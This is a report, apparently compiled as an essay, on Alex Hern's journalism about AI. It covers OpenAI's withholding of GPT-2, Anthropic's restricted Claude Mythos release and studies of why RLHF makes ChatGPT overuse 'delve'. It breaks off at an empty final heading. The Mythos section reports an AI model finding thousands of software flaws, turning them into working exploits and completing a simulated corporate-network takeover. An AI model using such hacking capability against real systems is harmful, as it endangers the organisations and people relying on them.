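# Alex Hern's journalism on artificial intelligence

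## Alex Hern's career and the forms his AI writing takes

Alex Hern writes about artificial intelligence (AI) for The Economist. Before that, he covered technology for 11 years at the Guardian, where he was UK technology editor and wrote the weekly newsletter TechScape. Three parts of his work are most relevant to this report. In 2019, he reported on GPT-2, a text-generating system that OpenAI at first declined to release in full. In 2024, he explained why ChatGPT overuses the word "delve". In 2025 and 2026, he spoke in several broadcasts about the catastrophic risks of AI and how governments might regulate it.

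The forms of Hern's writing on AI changed as he changed employers, and how much readers can learn about his own views from a piece depends on its form.

### From political blogging to The Economist

Hern graduated from St Peter's College, Oxford, in 2011 and worked as a parliamentary researcher before joining Left Foot Forward, a left-leaning British political blog. That October, Left Foot Forward (2011) published his reports on the resignation of the defence secretary, Liam Fox, and on National Health Service waiting times. By January 2012 the blog listed him as its intern. He signed ten posts from 23 to 30 January, none of them about technology, on subjects such as the London mayoral race, the wording of the Scottish referendum question and the effect of a shrinking economy on the government's deficit.

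The New Statesman, a political weekly, then hired him to run its economics blog, he told Newsworks, the marketing body for Britain's national newspapers. He gave no date, but the move came between those January posts and March 2013, when he was writing about Bitcoin for the magazine. He seems to have started covering technology through his work on economics.

Hern's Bitcoin posts are signed commentary, with arguments a reader can check. In *Bitcoin* (2013), a post of 14 March, Hern argued that the currency was in a bubble. The total value of all bitcoins had more than tripled since January, to a little over half a billion dollars, but use of the currency had not come close to tripling. Most transactions, by number, took place on a single gambling site, so most buyers were not buying bitcoins to spend. Hern compared them to investors in the South Sea bubble of 1720, few of whom, on Hern's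 reading, thought the shares had any innate value, and who expected to sell before the crash. Hern also noted that a rising price discourages spending, and made the point again in *Bitcoin is in hyperdeflation* (2013), published on 2 April, after the price had passed $100. That post quoted another journalist, Joe Weisenthal, who asked why anyone would buy a pizza with a bitcoin today if the bitcoin will be worth more tomorrow.

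Hern wrote in the March post, "The crash will come." It came in April, although by late November one bitcoin cost more than $1,000. This shows an early habit of comparing the excitement about a technology with figures for what people do with it, though it isn't evidence of what Hern thinks about AI.

He moved to the Guardian soon afterwards. Roush (2024), in *Guardian tech editor Hern is departing*, reported on 3 September 2024 that Hern was leaving after 11 years, which implies he joined in 2013. Roush lists AI as one of many subjects Hern covered, along with mobile malware, social-media privacy, virtual reality and search engines. Hern won Technology Journalist of the Year at the 2020 Press Awards for a series that included stories on TikTok's moderation guidelines and on Apple's Siri voice assistant, which he said had been spying on its users.

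Both of those stories were about how large technology companies behaved behind the scenes, which fits Hern's view of the purpose of journalism. He told Newsworks that without it, our view of the world is shaped by "what those with power want us to know". Asked for the best scoop by anyone, he chose Edward Snowden's 2013 leak of American surveillance secrets because, he said, it had destroyed trust between governments and the technology industry just before the industry's great boom.

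Roush's notice did not name Hern's next employer. SXSW London, a technology and culture festival, listed him in an undated speaker biography as The Economist's AI writer, "focusing on the science and technology of artificial intelligence". He must have joined after September 2024, and he was appearing in that role by 2025. The move narrowed his subject from the whole technology industry to AI, and most of what he writes no longer carries his name.

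### Large language models

GPT-2 and ChatGPT are both based on large language models, computer programs that learn from a very large amount of text to predict what comes next. Engineers cut the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a run of tokens, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Training compares that prediction with the token that actually came next and slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output, to make the correct token more probable. The adjustments are meant to reduce the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct token. This penalty is zero when *p* is 1 and grows without limit as *p* falls towards zero. To write, the model picks a token according to its own probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and predicts again. It can compose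 prose, answer questions and write computer code this way. Abilities that nobody deliberately built in can also appear. An unsigned Economist article on models of GPT-3's generation gave the example of adding 17 and 83. A pocket calculator can do that sum because someone designed it to, while the language models had picked up arithmetic as a side-effect of analysing patterns in text. ChatGPT is a large language model that OpenAI has trained further to follow instructions and hold a conversation.

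### Signed work at the Guardian

At the Guardian, Hern wrote news reports under his own name. They are good evidence of what he thought worth covering, whom he spoke to and which facts he put near the top, but weaker evidence of his opinions. Reporters conventionally keep their own views out of news copy, editors cut and rearrange it, and someone else usually writes the headline. It would therefore be a mistake to treat a headline on the 2019 GPT-2 story as Hern's verdict on the system.

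TechScape, a weekly newsletter, gave Hern more room. Newsworks announced that the first edition, on 13 July, would be about a controversial new AI tool that might show the future of work or might be a cover for intellectual property theft. The announcement gives no year, but Hern spoke of preparing the launch in an interview about 15 months into the pandemic, so it was 2021. TechScape thus covered AI from its first issue, more than a year before ChatGPT came out. Hern planned to cover other technology too, promising readers everything "from the ways AI is changing the world" to how mesh networking, which links devices directly to each other, affects people's homes.

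Hern thought of the newsletter, TechScape, as a return to blogging. He told Newsworks that newsletters were close to what blogs might have become if social media had not killed them. TechScape is the Guardian work most like his Bitcoin posts, because in it he made arguments under his own name that readers could hold him to. It is the best place to look for his opinions from his time at the paper, and it includes the 2024 explanation of "delve".

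There is a large gap in the evidence, though. Nothing here rests on a reading of Hern's Guardian articles themselves, TechScape included. What follows about them comes from other publishers, and from researchers who discussed his work or tested its claims. That is workable for GPT-2 and for "delve". It leaves no first-hand account of his reporting on several other stories:

- the Royal Free data deal, in which a London hospital trust gave the AI company DeepMind access to patient records
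- the algorithm that set British school-leavers' A-level grades in 2020, after the government had cancelled the exams
- the open letter of March 2023 that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems
- the international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023
- the crisis at OpenAI later that month, when the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and then took him back

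These stories are mostly about institutions, and cover who gets the data, who makes the rules and who controls a company. The GPT-2 and "delve" pieces are much more about what language models can do and why. An account of Hern's Guardian years based on those two pieces would probably make him look more like a science writer, and less like a reporter on power and policy, than he was.

### Unsigned work at The Economist

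The Economist prints almost all of its articles without the writer's name. On a page about its editorial practices that was online in October 2021, it attributed this partly to tradition. Many newspapers once left their articles unsigned, and The Economist has continued to do so. James Wilson, who founded it in 1843, wrote nearly all of the first few issues himself. He left his articles unsigned and used "we" to give the impression of a larger staff.

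Anonymity at The Economist now lets a whole staff write as one. All the editorial staff may attend the weekly meetings to debate the leaders, the articles in which the paper gives its opinion. Journalists often work on articles together, and editors rewrite some of them heavily. The Economist calls the result the work of a "hive mind", but says the main reason for anonymity is that "what is written is more important than who writes it".

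Researchers and editors also share responsibility for an article. A research department checks the edited copy, comparing it with original sources where it can, and takes its queries to the author or the editor. The relevant editor makes the final decision. The Economist also says that its stories combine news and analysis with the paper's own perspective, which it traces to 19th-century classical liberalism. An article on AI regulation that Hern drafted could therefore end with a conclusion the paper had reached without him.

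The Economist makes a few exceptions to its practice of publishing without bylines. Its monthly special reports, each a set of articles on one topic, nearly always have a single author, who is named once at the start, and retiring editors sign a farewell editorial. Otherwise the practice has held. *Storied, faceless, and stubbornly profitable* (Tani, 2026) describes a publication with no bylines and a unified voice, and adds that its journalists have long grumbled that anonymity hurts their careers by making it harder to get on television or attract another employer. The trade site Journalism.co.uk still used the phrase "byline-free" in May 2026, in *How The Economist captures the young generation in the age of AI*.

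Readers can easily misattribute unsigned articles. Hern did not write The Economist's article about arithmetic, for example, which came out while he was still at the Guardian. Its author found it hard to read some accounts of pictures made with the help of AI models "without the feeling" that something with a real understanding of the world had produced them. A reader who came across this opinion on a disputed question without a date might well credit it to Hern, because it appeared in The Economist and concerns the subject he now covers.

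The rest of this report therefore attributes an unsigned Economist article to Hern only where he or The Economist has said he wrote it. His job title, a familiar subject or a familiar turn of phrase is not enough. This rule almost certainly excludes some articles he did write, perhaps most of them, but guessing would be worse because it would credit him with opinions that belong to a colleague or to the paper as a whole.

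### Podcasts and filmed interviews

According to its 2021 page, The Economist drops its anonymity when its journalists appear in its audio and video, and many of them also posted on Twitter under their own names. It has since expanded the work in which it names journalists, for commercial reasons. Tani reported that the median age of a subscriber had risen from 51 in 2015 to 61, and that the company had put millions of pounds into Insider, a video series that began in late 2025 and was meant to make its anonymous writers recognisable. *The Economist is putting writers in front of the camera* (Roush, 2026) cited a New York Times report on a further step, Economist Play, a section of the mobile app with shows hosted by the paper's correspondents. Company figures in Digiday showed that three-quarters of subscribers had engaged with Insider by the time Economist Play was on its way.

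Hern has also appeared as a guest on other organisations' podcasts. In all these settings he answers questions under his own name.

Spoken remarks have their own weaknesses as evidence. The host chooses the questions, and people speak less carefully than they write. When he appears on someone else's podcast, The Economist's researchers have not checked his figures beforehand. When he discusses something The Economist has published, it can be hard to tell whether he is giving his own opinion or explaining the paper's. A passing remark in an interview therefore deserves less weight than a point he argues at length or makes more than once. Even so, the broadcasts of 2025 and 2026 are a better guide to his current views on AI than any unsigned article.

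## OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2, and how the press reported it

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI, then a non-profit research group in San Francisco, announced a large language model called GPT-2 but declined to publish the full version because it feared people might misuse it. Its blog post, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), described a model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. OpenAI found the pages by following links that Reddit users had posted and others had upvoted. GPT-2 had the same design as an earlier model, GPT, but more than ten times the parameters and training data.

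GPT-2 could continue an opening passage for a page or more. On subjects that came up often in its training data, such as Brexit or Miley Cyrus, OpenAI got a reasonable result about half the time. The model did worse on technical subjects, and it sometimes repeated itself or described fires burning under water. OpenAI said in a footnote that it had picked the published samples by hand. GPT-2 also set records on several standard tests without any training for them. On the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests whether a system can work out what an ambiguous pronoun refers to, it scored 70.7%. The previous record was 63.7%, and people score above 92%.

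OpenAI published a much smaller version of GPT-2, a technical paper and the code for generating text. It withheld the training data, the training code and the full model's weights, the parameter values needed to run it. It was concerned about misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or faked social media posts, and spam and phishing. In its post, OpenAI called the decision an experiment and wrote, "we are not sure that it is the right decision today". It also conceded that other researchers could reproduce the model, and hoped only to limit how many did so at first and to gain time for a discussion. The post does not contain the words "too dangerous to release".

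### Hern's headline and the phrase that outlived it

Hern (2019) covered the announcement for the Guardian the same day, under the headline "New AI fake text generator may be too dangerous to release, say creators". The words "say creators" make the headline a report of OpenAI's opinion rather than a statement about the generator itself.

The headline's "may be" fairly represents OpenAI's position. According to The Next Web, a technology news site, OpenAI later explained that it wasn't completely sure the model was safe, and hadn't meant journalists to think it knew the model was dangerous. "Say creators" is harder to defend, because OpenAI's blog post is milder than the headline. In writing, OpenAI had expressed concern about large language models in general, and its representatives repeated afterwards that they were worried about such systems more than about GPT-2. They may have spoken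 more strongly to reporters beforehand. The article's web address instead describes an AI backed by Elon Musk that writes convincing news fiction. Web addresses often preserve a working headline, so the paper may originally have planned a headline that didn't focus on danger.

Other outlets used different angles to attract readers. *This Article Is Fake News. But It’s Also The Work of AI* (Kahn, 2019) led with what the model could do. The headline on the Irish trade site TechCentral.ie, *AI fake text generator hobbled over fear of ‘malicious applications’*, used OpenAI's phrase and was probably the most accurate of the three without being dull.

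Other coverage soon dropped the qualifications. The Gradient's *OpenAI*, an essay calling for the full model's release, mentioned widespread coverage about AI research becoming "too dangerous to release". The Next Web complained of many reports about an AI too dangerous for anyone to release, and thought the public probably still believed this. By April 2026, the phrase had become a quotation in The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*, which opens by stating that OpenAI "declared" GPT-2 "too dangerous to release". That version restores the attribution to the creators but omits "may be", so it credits OpenAI with a certainty it had disclaimed. Nothing ties this to Hern's headline in particular, since many newsrooms were working from the same briefing.

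The Next Web thought most of the reporting underneath the headlines was "quite deep". It didn't single out Hern's story, for praise or blame.

### The charge of hype

OpenAI had emailed selected journalists in advance under an embargo, an agreement to publish nothing before a set time. Embargoes are routine, but researchers were angry about who had been given access. Matt Gardner, who works on language processing, wrote that journalists had seen the large model while no researcher he knew of had, and that OpenAI had deliberately hyped the story. If Gardner was right, a reporter preparing a story for 14 February would have struggled to find an independent expert who had used the model. Even after publication, as VentureBeat pointed out, other researchers could not fully verify OpenAI's results without the full model.

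Another complaint was that GPT-2 was nothing new. The Next Web attributed the achievement to having the resources to train a bigger model than anyone else, and proposed the headline "OpenAI improves machine learning model for text generator." That headline describes the engineering accurately but omits the decision to withhold the model, which was the unusual part and a legitimate news story. The site had a stronger case in objecting to the email itself, half of which was about one system and half about the ethics of releasing AI systems in general. Journalists who received the two together could easily confuse them.

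Several researchers suspected that OpenAI had withheld GPT-2 for publicity. VentureBeat reported that François Chollet, who created the Keras programming library, had called the affair fear-mongering and a publicity stunt. Packt Hub collected similar reactions from Twitter. Anima Anandkumar accused OpenAI of spreading fear and obstructing science while others were actively researching such models. Mark Riedl called it a "win-win-win" for OpenAI because the work was good, withholding it made it look even better, and the company got to talk about saving the world. Riedl's account is more persuasive because it doesn't assume bad faith. Withholding a model attracts attention whether or not anyone intends it to, so the attention isn't evidence that OpenAI wanted publicity.

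### The case for caution

Jeremy Howard of fast.ai, a group that teaches machine learning, had helped develop some of the methods behind models like GPT-2 and had been warning about their misuse for some time. In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, Howard (2019) agreed that the model contained no algorithmic leap but thought the "nothing to see here" reaction missed the point. Every layperson he had spoken to was stunned. He argued that the hard part in the history of technology has usually been showing that something can be done at all, and that people had ignored the warnings until OpenAI showed them what was possible.

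Howard then estimated how much protection withholding the model gave. The earlier GPT had taken eight graphics processors a month to train. A model ten times the size would need about 80 processors for a month, or ten rented servers at roughly $5,300 each, for a total of about $50,000. Trial and error might double that. A group willing to wait ten months could instead buy eight processors and a machine to put them in for about $20,000.

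Withholding the weights would delay most people by at least a couple of months, which Howard thought worthwhile. In computer security, someone who finds a flaw is expected to help others prepare before publishing the details, and an attack that comes without such warning, known as a zero-day, can do enormous damage. But a foreign government trying to sway an election, which Howard considered the most serious threat, could afford the $100,000 cost. Those priced out would be the small organisations that might have used the model to study and fight disinformation. Asked whether OpenAI should release GPT-2, he wrote, "Frankly, I don't know."

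The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* supported OpenAI's decision. It argued that although people had coped with Photoshop, fake media had never been so easy to make, and the public had never relied so heavily on social media for the truth. This is a reason for developers to make a habit of considering misuse, even if GPT-2 itself turned out to be harmless.

### Nine months of staged release

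In May, OpenAI moved from refusal to a staged release, in which a developer publishes smaller versions of a model first and larger ones later, watching for misuse in between. *Forbidden knowledge in machine learning* (2019), a scholarly paper on the limits of publication, lists the stages: 124 million parameters in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. OpenAI's early posts give slightly lower figures for the three smaller models. Meanwhile, OpenAI shared the larger versions with selected outside researchers.

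In August OpenAI reported that it had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, none of which had published a full-size model. It also reported a study in which its partners at Cornell University showed people news articles written with GPT-2. In one group, 72% judged the articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. A person had selected from the model's outputs, as a propagandist presumably would, so the figure reflects both the model and the human selection. OpenAI said such findings made it more cautious. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), the company's report on the process, also lists benefits that withholding the model delays, including help with prose, poetry and programming.

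Cornell's next survey, by contrast, gave OpenAI a reason to release the full model. People rated the credibility of GPT-2's text out of ten, giving the 355-million-parameter version 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. Most of the increase came between the first two versions, which OpenAI had already released. OpenAI released the full model in November, after other developers had released larger ones, partly to complete its test of staged release. It wrote that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

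That sentence doesn't show that the February warning was wrong, though people have since cited it as proof. OpenAI wrote it on the day it published the full model, so it covers a period when the public had only the smaller versions, and had the 774-million-parameter one only since August. OpenAI would have written the same sentence if withholding the full model had worked perfectly.

Misuse would also have been hard to spot. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the full model's output, but in August the company had estimated that a usable detector would need to be right at least 99.9% of the time. If 100 articles out of 10,000 were synthetic, a detector that was right 95% of the time about both kinds would flag 95 of the synthetic articles and 495 of the 9,900 that people wrote. More than four-fifths of the flagged articles would then be genuine. OpenAI admitted that it could not know of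 every threat. Another partner, the Middlebury Institute's centre on terrorism, had shown that extremists could train GPT-2 further to write propaganda for white supremacy, jihadist Islamism and two other ideologies, but not that anyone was doing so.

Better evidence came five years later from Jack Clark, who had been OpenAI's policy director and the public face of the decision. Clark (2024) reviewed OpenAI's list of feared misuses in *Import AI 375*, an issue of his newsletter, and found that all of them had happened, but mostly much later, with much better systems, and with less serious effects than he had expected. The most disruptive use so far was one OpenAI hadn't listed, the mass production of low-grade text to make money online. Clark thought OpenAI had done too few experiments to support its claims. For instance, it had compared synthetic news with real news but had no evidence for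 its fear of impersonation. He also suspected that withholding the model had led to more copies of it, because people wanted to prove OpenAI wrong. He estimated that the cost of training a GPT-2 had fallen from perhaps $100,000 to $500, so no developer could have contained the technology for long.

Clark had good reason to defend the decision, which makes his account of its flaws more credible. He says OpenAI was right about the kinds of harm but wrong about when they would arrive and how bad they would be. A headline has little room for that distinction. Readers of "may be too dangerous to release" would naturally have thought the danger was immediate and came from GPT-2 itself.

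### The argument returns with Mythos

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic, which Clark and other former OpenAI staff had founded, announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview and gave it only to organisations that would use it to find and fix software flaws. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was also a named author of the GPT-2 post. By then Hern was writing about AI for The Economist. Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model* noted that no major developer had judged a system too dangerous for the public since GPT-2. The old suspicion of hype also returned. In *Anthropics Mythos AI heralds a new era of cybersecurity* (2026), a column on the writer John Naughton's website, cynics recall GPT-2 as a "stunt" and ask whether Anthropic is generating hype or behaving responsibly. The column's answer is "probably a bit of both".

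The evidence was much stronger this time. Anthropic reported that Mythos had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The Decoder reported that Anthropic's previous model had turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos did so 181 times. The AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that tests advanced models, found that Mythos succeeded at 73% of expert-level hacking tasks, none of which any model could do before April 2025. Mythos also completed a simulated 32-step takeover of a corporate network, which AISI thought would take a highly skilled person 20 hours.

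But AISI's simulated networks had almost no defences, and Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, compared the result to scoring against the world's worst goalkeeper. Peter Swire of the Georgia Institute of Technology told Scientific American that the announcement was "a PR success, if nothing else", and that many professors in the field saw roughly what they had expected. Both still considered Mythos a significant advance, whereas the critics in 2019 doubted there was anything to fear.

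In October, *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reported Amodei's account of the Mythos release. Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models in February and made them generally available in June, once it had stronger safeguards against cyberattacks. Amodei believed Anthropic had lost much of its lead of several months by waiting. That month, Anthropic said that a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. As with GPT-2, withholding the model gained a few months at most. In 2019 OpenAI and its partners could use that time mainly for study and argument, while the companies with early access to Mythos could use it to fix their software.

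## Why ChatGPT says "delve": an explanation and the research that tested it

In April 2024 Hern used his Guardian newsletter, TechScape, to explain why ChatGPT uses the word "delve" so often. He argued that AI companies pay people in African countries to help train their models, and that the models picked up the word from those workers because it is common in Nigerian business English. Researchers who have since tested parts of this explanation have found some evidence that feedback from human raters makes models overuse certain words, but very little evidence that Nigerian English is the source of "delve".

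### How "delve" became a sign of AI writing

"Delve" became more common after ChatGPT came out in late 2022. Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, found that "delves" rose from 0.21 uses per million words in 2020 to 14.38 in early 2024 in the abstracts on PubMed, a database of biomedical research. The word is still fairly rare. Language Log's *Are LLMs writing PubMed articles?* gives a 2024 count of 5,526 for "delve" in all its forms, compared with 108,616 for "explore".

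On 7 April 2024 Paul Graham, an American investor, wrote on X that an email proposing a project to him had used "delve", which he took as a sign that ChatGPT had written it. More than 17 million people viewed the post, and many Nigerians objected. *AI systems and the reproduction of (standard) language ideologies in World Englishes* (Ugwuanyi, 2026) collects some of their replies. One user said that Nigerians had learned such words at school and used them in formal writing long before AI. The novelist Elnathan John called Graham's remark "dangerous and colonial", and recalled that schools had flogged pupils for speaking their own languages.

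Hern's newsletter appeared nine days later. Ugwuanyi, a linguist at the University of Nigeria, quotes its central passage, where Hern wrote that "delve" is much more common in Nigerian business English than in England or the US. The result, Hern wrote, was "an AI system that writes slightly like an African". The programmer Simon Willison credited the idea to Hern and called it "a pretty solid theory" in a blog post with the same title as the newsletter, *How cheap, outsourced labour in Africa is shaping AI English*.

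Their accounts differ on how the workers helped train the model. In the passage Ugwuanyi quotes, the workers supplied examples of good answers for the model to copy. Willison describes them comparing a model's answers and voting for the best. These are separate steps in training, and "delve" is much more likely to have come from the voting.

### How human feedback changes a model's vocabulary

Both steps belong to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which adjusts a model towards answers that human raters prefer. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how OpenAI used it to make InstructGPT, the direct predecessor of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired 40 contractors and worked in three steps:

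1. Contractors wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them.
2. For each of 33,000 prompts, the model produced between four and nine answers and a contractor ranked them. OpenAI used the rankings to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a score *r*. The scores are set so that the probability of a contractor preferring answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(*r*A − *r*B)).
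3. The language model answered another 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and an algorithm adjusted the language model to make high-scoring answers more probable. A penalty, with a weight β of 0.02, discouraged it from drifting too far from the model made in step 1.

Raters' own vocabulary enters the training data directly in step 1, but probably in amounts too small to matter. InstructGPT's example answers totalled roughly 620,000 tokens. *Stylistic Transfer from Annotator Communities to Large Language Models* (Chooi, 2026) found only five word pairs containing "delve" in about 400,000 words of written Nigerian English. At that rate, the example answers would have contained fewer than ten uses of the word, even if Nigerians had written all of them. This doesn't rule out a direct effect, because ChatGPT was also trained on data that OpenAI has not published.

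Steps 2 and 3 can turn a very slight preference into a large change. In theory, the best possible outcome of step 3 multiplies the original probability of each answer by an amount proportional to e^(*r*/β). If raters choose one style of answer over another 52.4% of the time, the difference in *r* is about 0.096. With β at 0.02, that multiplies the odds of the favoured style over the other by about 120. Real training stops well short of this, and reward models make mistakes, but a rater could easily have a preference of that size without knowing it.

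Hern's explanation works in this way only if Africans did a good share of the rating, use "delve" more than other English speakers do, and prefer answers that contain it. The model must also learn the word from that preference.

### Who the raters were

OpenAI has published very little about this. Nineteen of the InstructGPT contractors answered a demographic survey, in which 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. One was Zimbabwean and none were Nigerian. The raters in an earlier OpenAI project, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), were more likely to be white and American.

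Nigerians may well have joined later. OpenAI found some of its InstructGPT contractors through Scale AI, which runs a platform for such work called Remotasks. Scale AI's *Scale and Remotasks* (2023) says the company's employees and contractors around the world supported RLHF. Okinyi's *Impact of Remotasks' Closure on Kenyan Workers* (2024) records that Nigerians used Remotasks until March 2024, when it closed thousands of African workers' accounts. Tech Policy Press' *How AI Hype Masks the Exploitation of African Workers* also draws on interviews with people in Nigeria, Kenya and South Africa who train models like ChatGPT.

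Time magazine reported in 2023 that OpenAI had used Kenyan workers, employed by a company called Sama, to make ChatGPT less toxic. Sama replied that it paid between $210 and $323 a month, according to African Arguments' *The invisible labour of Africa in the Digital Revolution*. This is the best-known case of African labour at OpenAI, and it supports Hern's point about cheap outsourced labour. It is weaker evidence than it looks for his explanation of "delve", because labelling toxic text is a different job from choosing the better of two helpful answers. It is plausible that some Nigerians rated ChatGPT's answers, but nobody outside the companies knows how many, or whether there were enough to affect its word choice.

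### Whether Nigerians use "delve" more

Chooi's small count supports Hern's explanation. Word pairs containing "delve" made up about four times as large a share of all pairs in the Nigerian texts as in a sample of American ones. But the Nigerian figure is based on the same five pairs, which could come from only two or three uses of the word. The two collections also contain different kinds of writing.

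Other checks have found evidence against Hern's explanation. Juzek and Ward looked for ChatGPT's overused words in the International Corpus of English, which has about a million words for most national varieties, and found no variety in which they were especially common. Ugwuanyi searched a much larger collection of online news and found that "delve into" was most frequent in several Asian Englishes, including those of Malaysia, Hong Kong and India. Neither Nigeria nor Ghana was near the top. This is good evidence that the word is not especially Nigerian, but it is not conclusive. Hern wrote about business English, which is a different register from news. The collection also runs from 2010 to the present, so if the national figures cover all those years, some of the differences may come from journalists using ChatGPT.

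The Nigerians who answered Graham can reliably report from experience that "delve" is an ordinary word in their formal writing, but not that it is more ordinary there than in India or Malaysia. Hern's explanation would fit the published figures better with Asian raters in place of African ones, since Filipinos and Bangladeshis were the largest groups in OpenAI's survey. That version is only a guess, and the countries do not match exactly.

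It is also unclear how much raters can use their own English at work. Ugwuanyi cites interviews with data workers in several countries, including Nigeria, who felt constrained by quality rules based on Western norms. OpenAI selected its InstructGPT contractors partly by how closely their rankings agreed with its own researchers' rankings, with a rough cutoff of 75%. A process like this would tend to keep a national habit of speech out of the model.

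### The 21 overused words and the first experiment

Juzek and Ward, who credit the Nigerian hypothesis to Hern, began their 2024 study by establishing which words ChatGPT overuses. They compared word frequencies in PubMed abstracts from 2020 and 2024 and chose the 50 words with the largest increases, excluding those with an obvious explanation, such as "omicron". They then had ChatGPT-3.5 summarise 10,000 abstracts from 2020 and write new abstracts from the summaries. Twenty-one of the 50 words, including "delve", "intricate", "underscores" and "showcasing", were also significantly more common in ChatGPT's versions than in the originals. The comparison ruled out words such as "mash", which had become ten times as common for reasons apparently unrelated to ChatGPT.

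ChatGPT seems to have acquired its habit of using these words after its initial training on text. Its abstracts contained "delves" 183 times per million words, compared with no more than about 3 in PubMed, Wikipedia, a collection of news and another large archive of scientific abstracts. These figures are evidence against the simpler explanation some people give, that ChatGPT learned the words from the internet. *Why Does A.I. Write Like … That?* (2025), an essay on AI prose, describes a version of the Nigerian theory along those lines, in which regional usages spread because models train on nearly everything online.

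To look for the point in training where the overuse began, Juzek and Ward tested two versions of Meta's Llama 2, one from before fine-tuning and RLHF and one from after. They measured how unexpected each version found a text, with lower scores meaning more predictable. Before the extra training, human abstracts scored 1.616 and ChatGPT's scored 1.633. Afterwards, they scored 1.051 and 0.886, so the extra training had made ChatGPT's style much more predictable than the human one. This is consistent with RLHF causing the overuse, but the scores reflect everything about the abstracts, not just the 21 words, and the comparison cannot separate the effect of RLHF from that of the other fine-tuning.

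Juzek and Ward then tested raters directly. They recruited 201 people in India and showed them pairs of abstracts about the same research, one containing at least three of the overused words and the other none. In half of these test pairs, the version with the overused words had "delve" in its first sentence. After exclusions, the 607 ratings of the test pairs showed no significant preference overall. When "delve" appeared in the first sentence, however, about 58% chose the version without it. For the other pairs, about 52% chose the version with the overused words, which is well within the range of chance.

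The one experiment that asked raters about "delve" found that they disliked it. Juzek and Ward suspect that by 2024 their participants, who were mostly young and probably interested in technology, had heard that the word was a sign of AI. That seems right to me. If so, the experiment is weak evidence about people who rated answers before ChatGPT existed and had no reason to be wary of the word. The texts were also somewhat artificial, because ChatGPT had to include words like "surpasses" whether or not they fit the research.

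### The follow-up on human feedback

Juzek and Ward tried to avoid both problems in their next study, *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025). They took the first halves of nearly 10,000 PubMed abstracts and had two versions of Llama 3.2 continue them, one from before training on human feedback and one from after. The later version used "nuanced" 51.4 times per million words, against 0.6 for the earlier one, and "underscore" 124.9 times, against 4.3. Of 32 words that researchers had already identified as typical of AI writing, 28 were more common in the later version.

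Juzek and Ward scored words by how much their use had increased between the two versions. They had Llama write 500 abstracts from each of 50 sets of notes, and picked 30 pairs of similar length in which one abstract scored much higher than the other. They recruited 400 people from countries where AI companies might hire raters, 90% of them in Africa and 10% in South-East Asia. Each judged 20 of these pairs. Nearly half failed attention checks, read too fast or finished too few items, which left 4,039 ratings.

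Participants chose the abstract with more of the high-scoring words 52.4% of the time. Juzek and Ward report this as highly significant (p < 0.01), but that test treats every rating as independent, although each person gave many. Their regression accounts for this and gives the same share, with a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points. The regression's very small p-value comes from comparing the share with zero. The share is only about one and a half standard errors above 50%, the rate expected from random choice, so the difference could easily be chance. The experiment therefore supports the RLHF explanation less strongly than Juzek and Ward suggest, and the before-and-after comparison of Llama is the better evidence.

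Even a firm result would not have settled whether Hern's explanation was right. Because "delve" had become notorious, Juzek and Ward excluded every abstract that contained it or any of the 20 other words their first study had covered. They also had no British or American participants for comparison, so the experiment could not show whether Africans like these words more than other people do. They write that research has not yet substantiated the link to raters' dialects.

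Juzek and Ward suggest that raters in a hurry may instead treat impressive words as a sign of a good answer. This would preserve Hern's point about cheap labour without any role for Nigerian English, since badly paid people working against the clock would skim wherever they lived. Their experiment was poorly suited to detecting this, because they paid about $15 an hour and excluded the people who read fastest. Conditions also varied between projects. Of the 19 InstructGPT contractors who answered OpenAI's survey, 17 agreed that their pay was fair.

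### Whether a model picks up its raters' English

Chooi looked for the influence of Nigerian raters in the output of two Llama models. Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023, before Remotasks shut Nigerians out, and Llama 3.1 in July 2024, four months after. If Nigerians had helped train only the earlier model, its English might be more Nigerian than the later model's. Chooi compared the frequencies of word pairs in each model's output with those in Nigerian and American texts, using a distance that runs from 0 (identical frequencies) to 1 (no overlap).

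| Model | Distance from Nigerian English | Distance from US English | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, before feedback | 0.6913 | 0.7062 | 0.0149 |
| Llama 2, after feedback | 0.6946 | 0.7128 | 0.0182 |
| Llama 3.1, before feedback | 0.6915 | 0.7064 | 0.0149 |
| Llama 3.1, after feedback | 0.7091 | 0.7224 | 0.0133 |

Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 both moved away from Nigerian and American English, although Chooi concludes that Llama 2 moved towards Nigerian English and only Llama 3.1 moved away from it. Llama 2 moved less far from the Nigerian texts than from the American ones, but the difference between the two distances changed by only 0.0033. Llama 2 also avoided contractions such as "it's", which Chooi connects with the formality of Nigerian English. Meta could have changed many other things between the two models, though, and Chooi only infers from Meta's business ties with Scale AI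 that Nigerians worked on Llama 2.

The results for "delve" itself do not support Hern's explanation. After feedback, Llama 2's output had seven word pairs containing the word and Llama 3.1's had twelve, in samples of similar size. Llama 3.1, which Nigerians probably did not train, therefore used it more. Chooi rightly considers the numbers too small to support a conclusion.

### "The final indignity"

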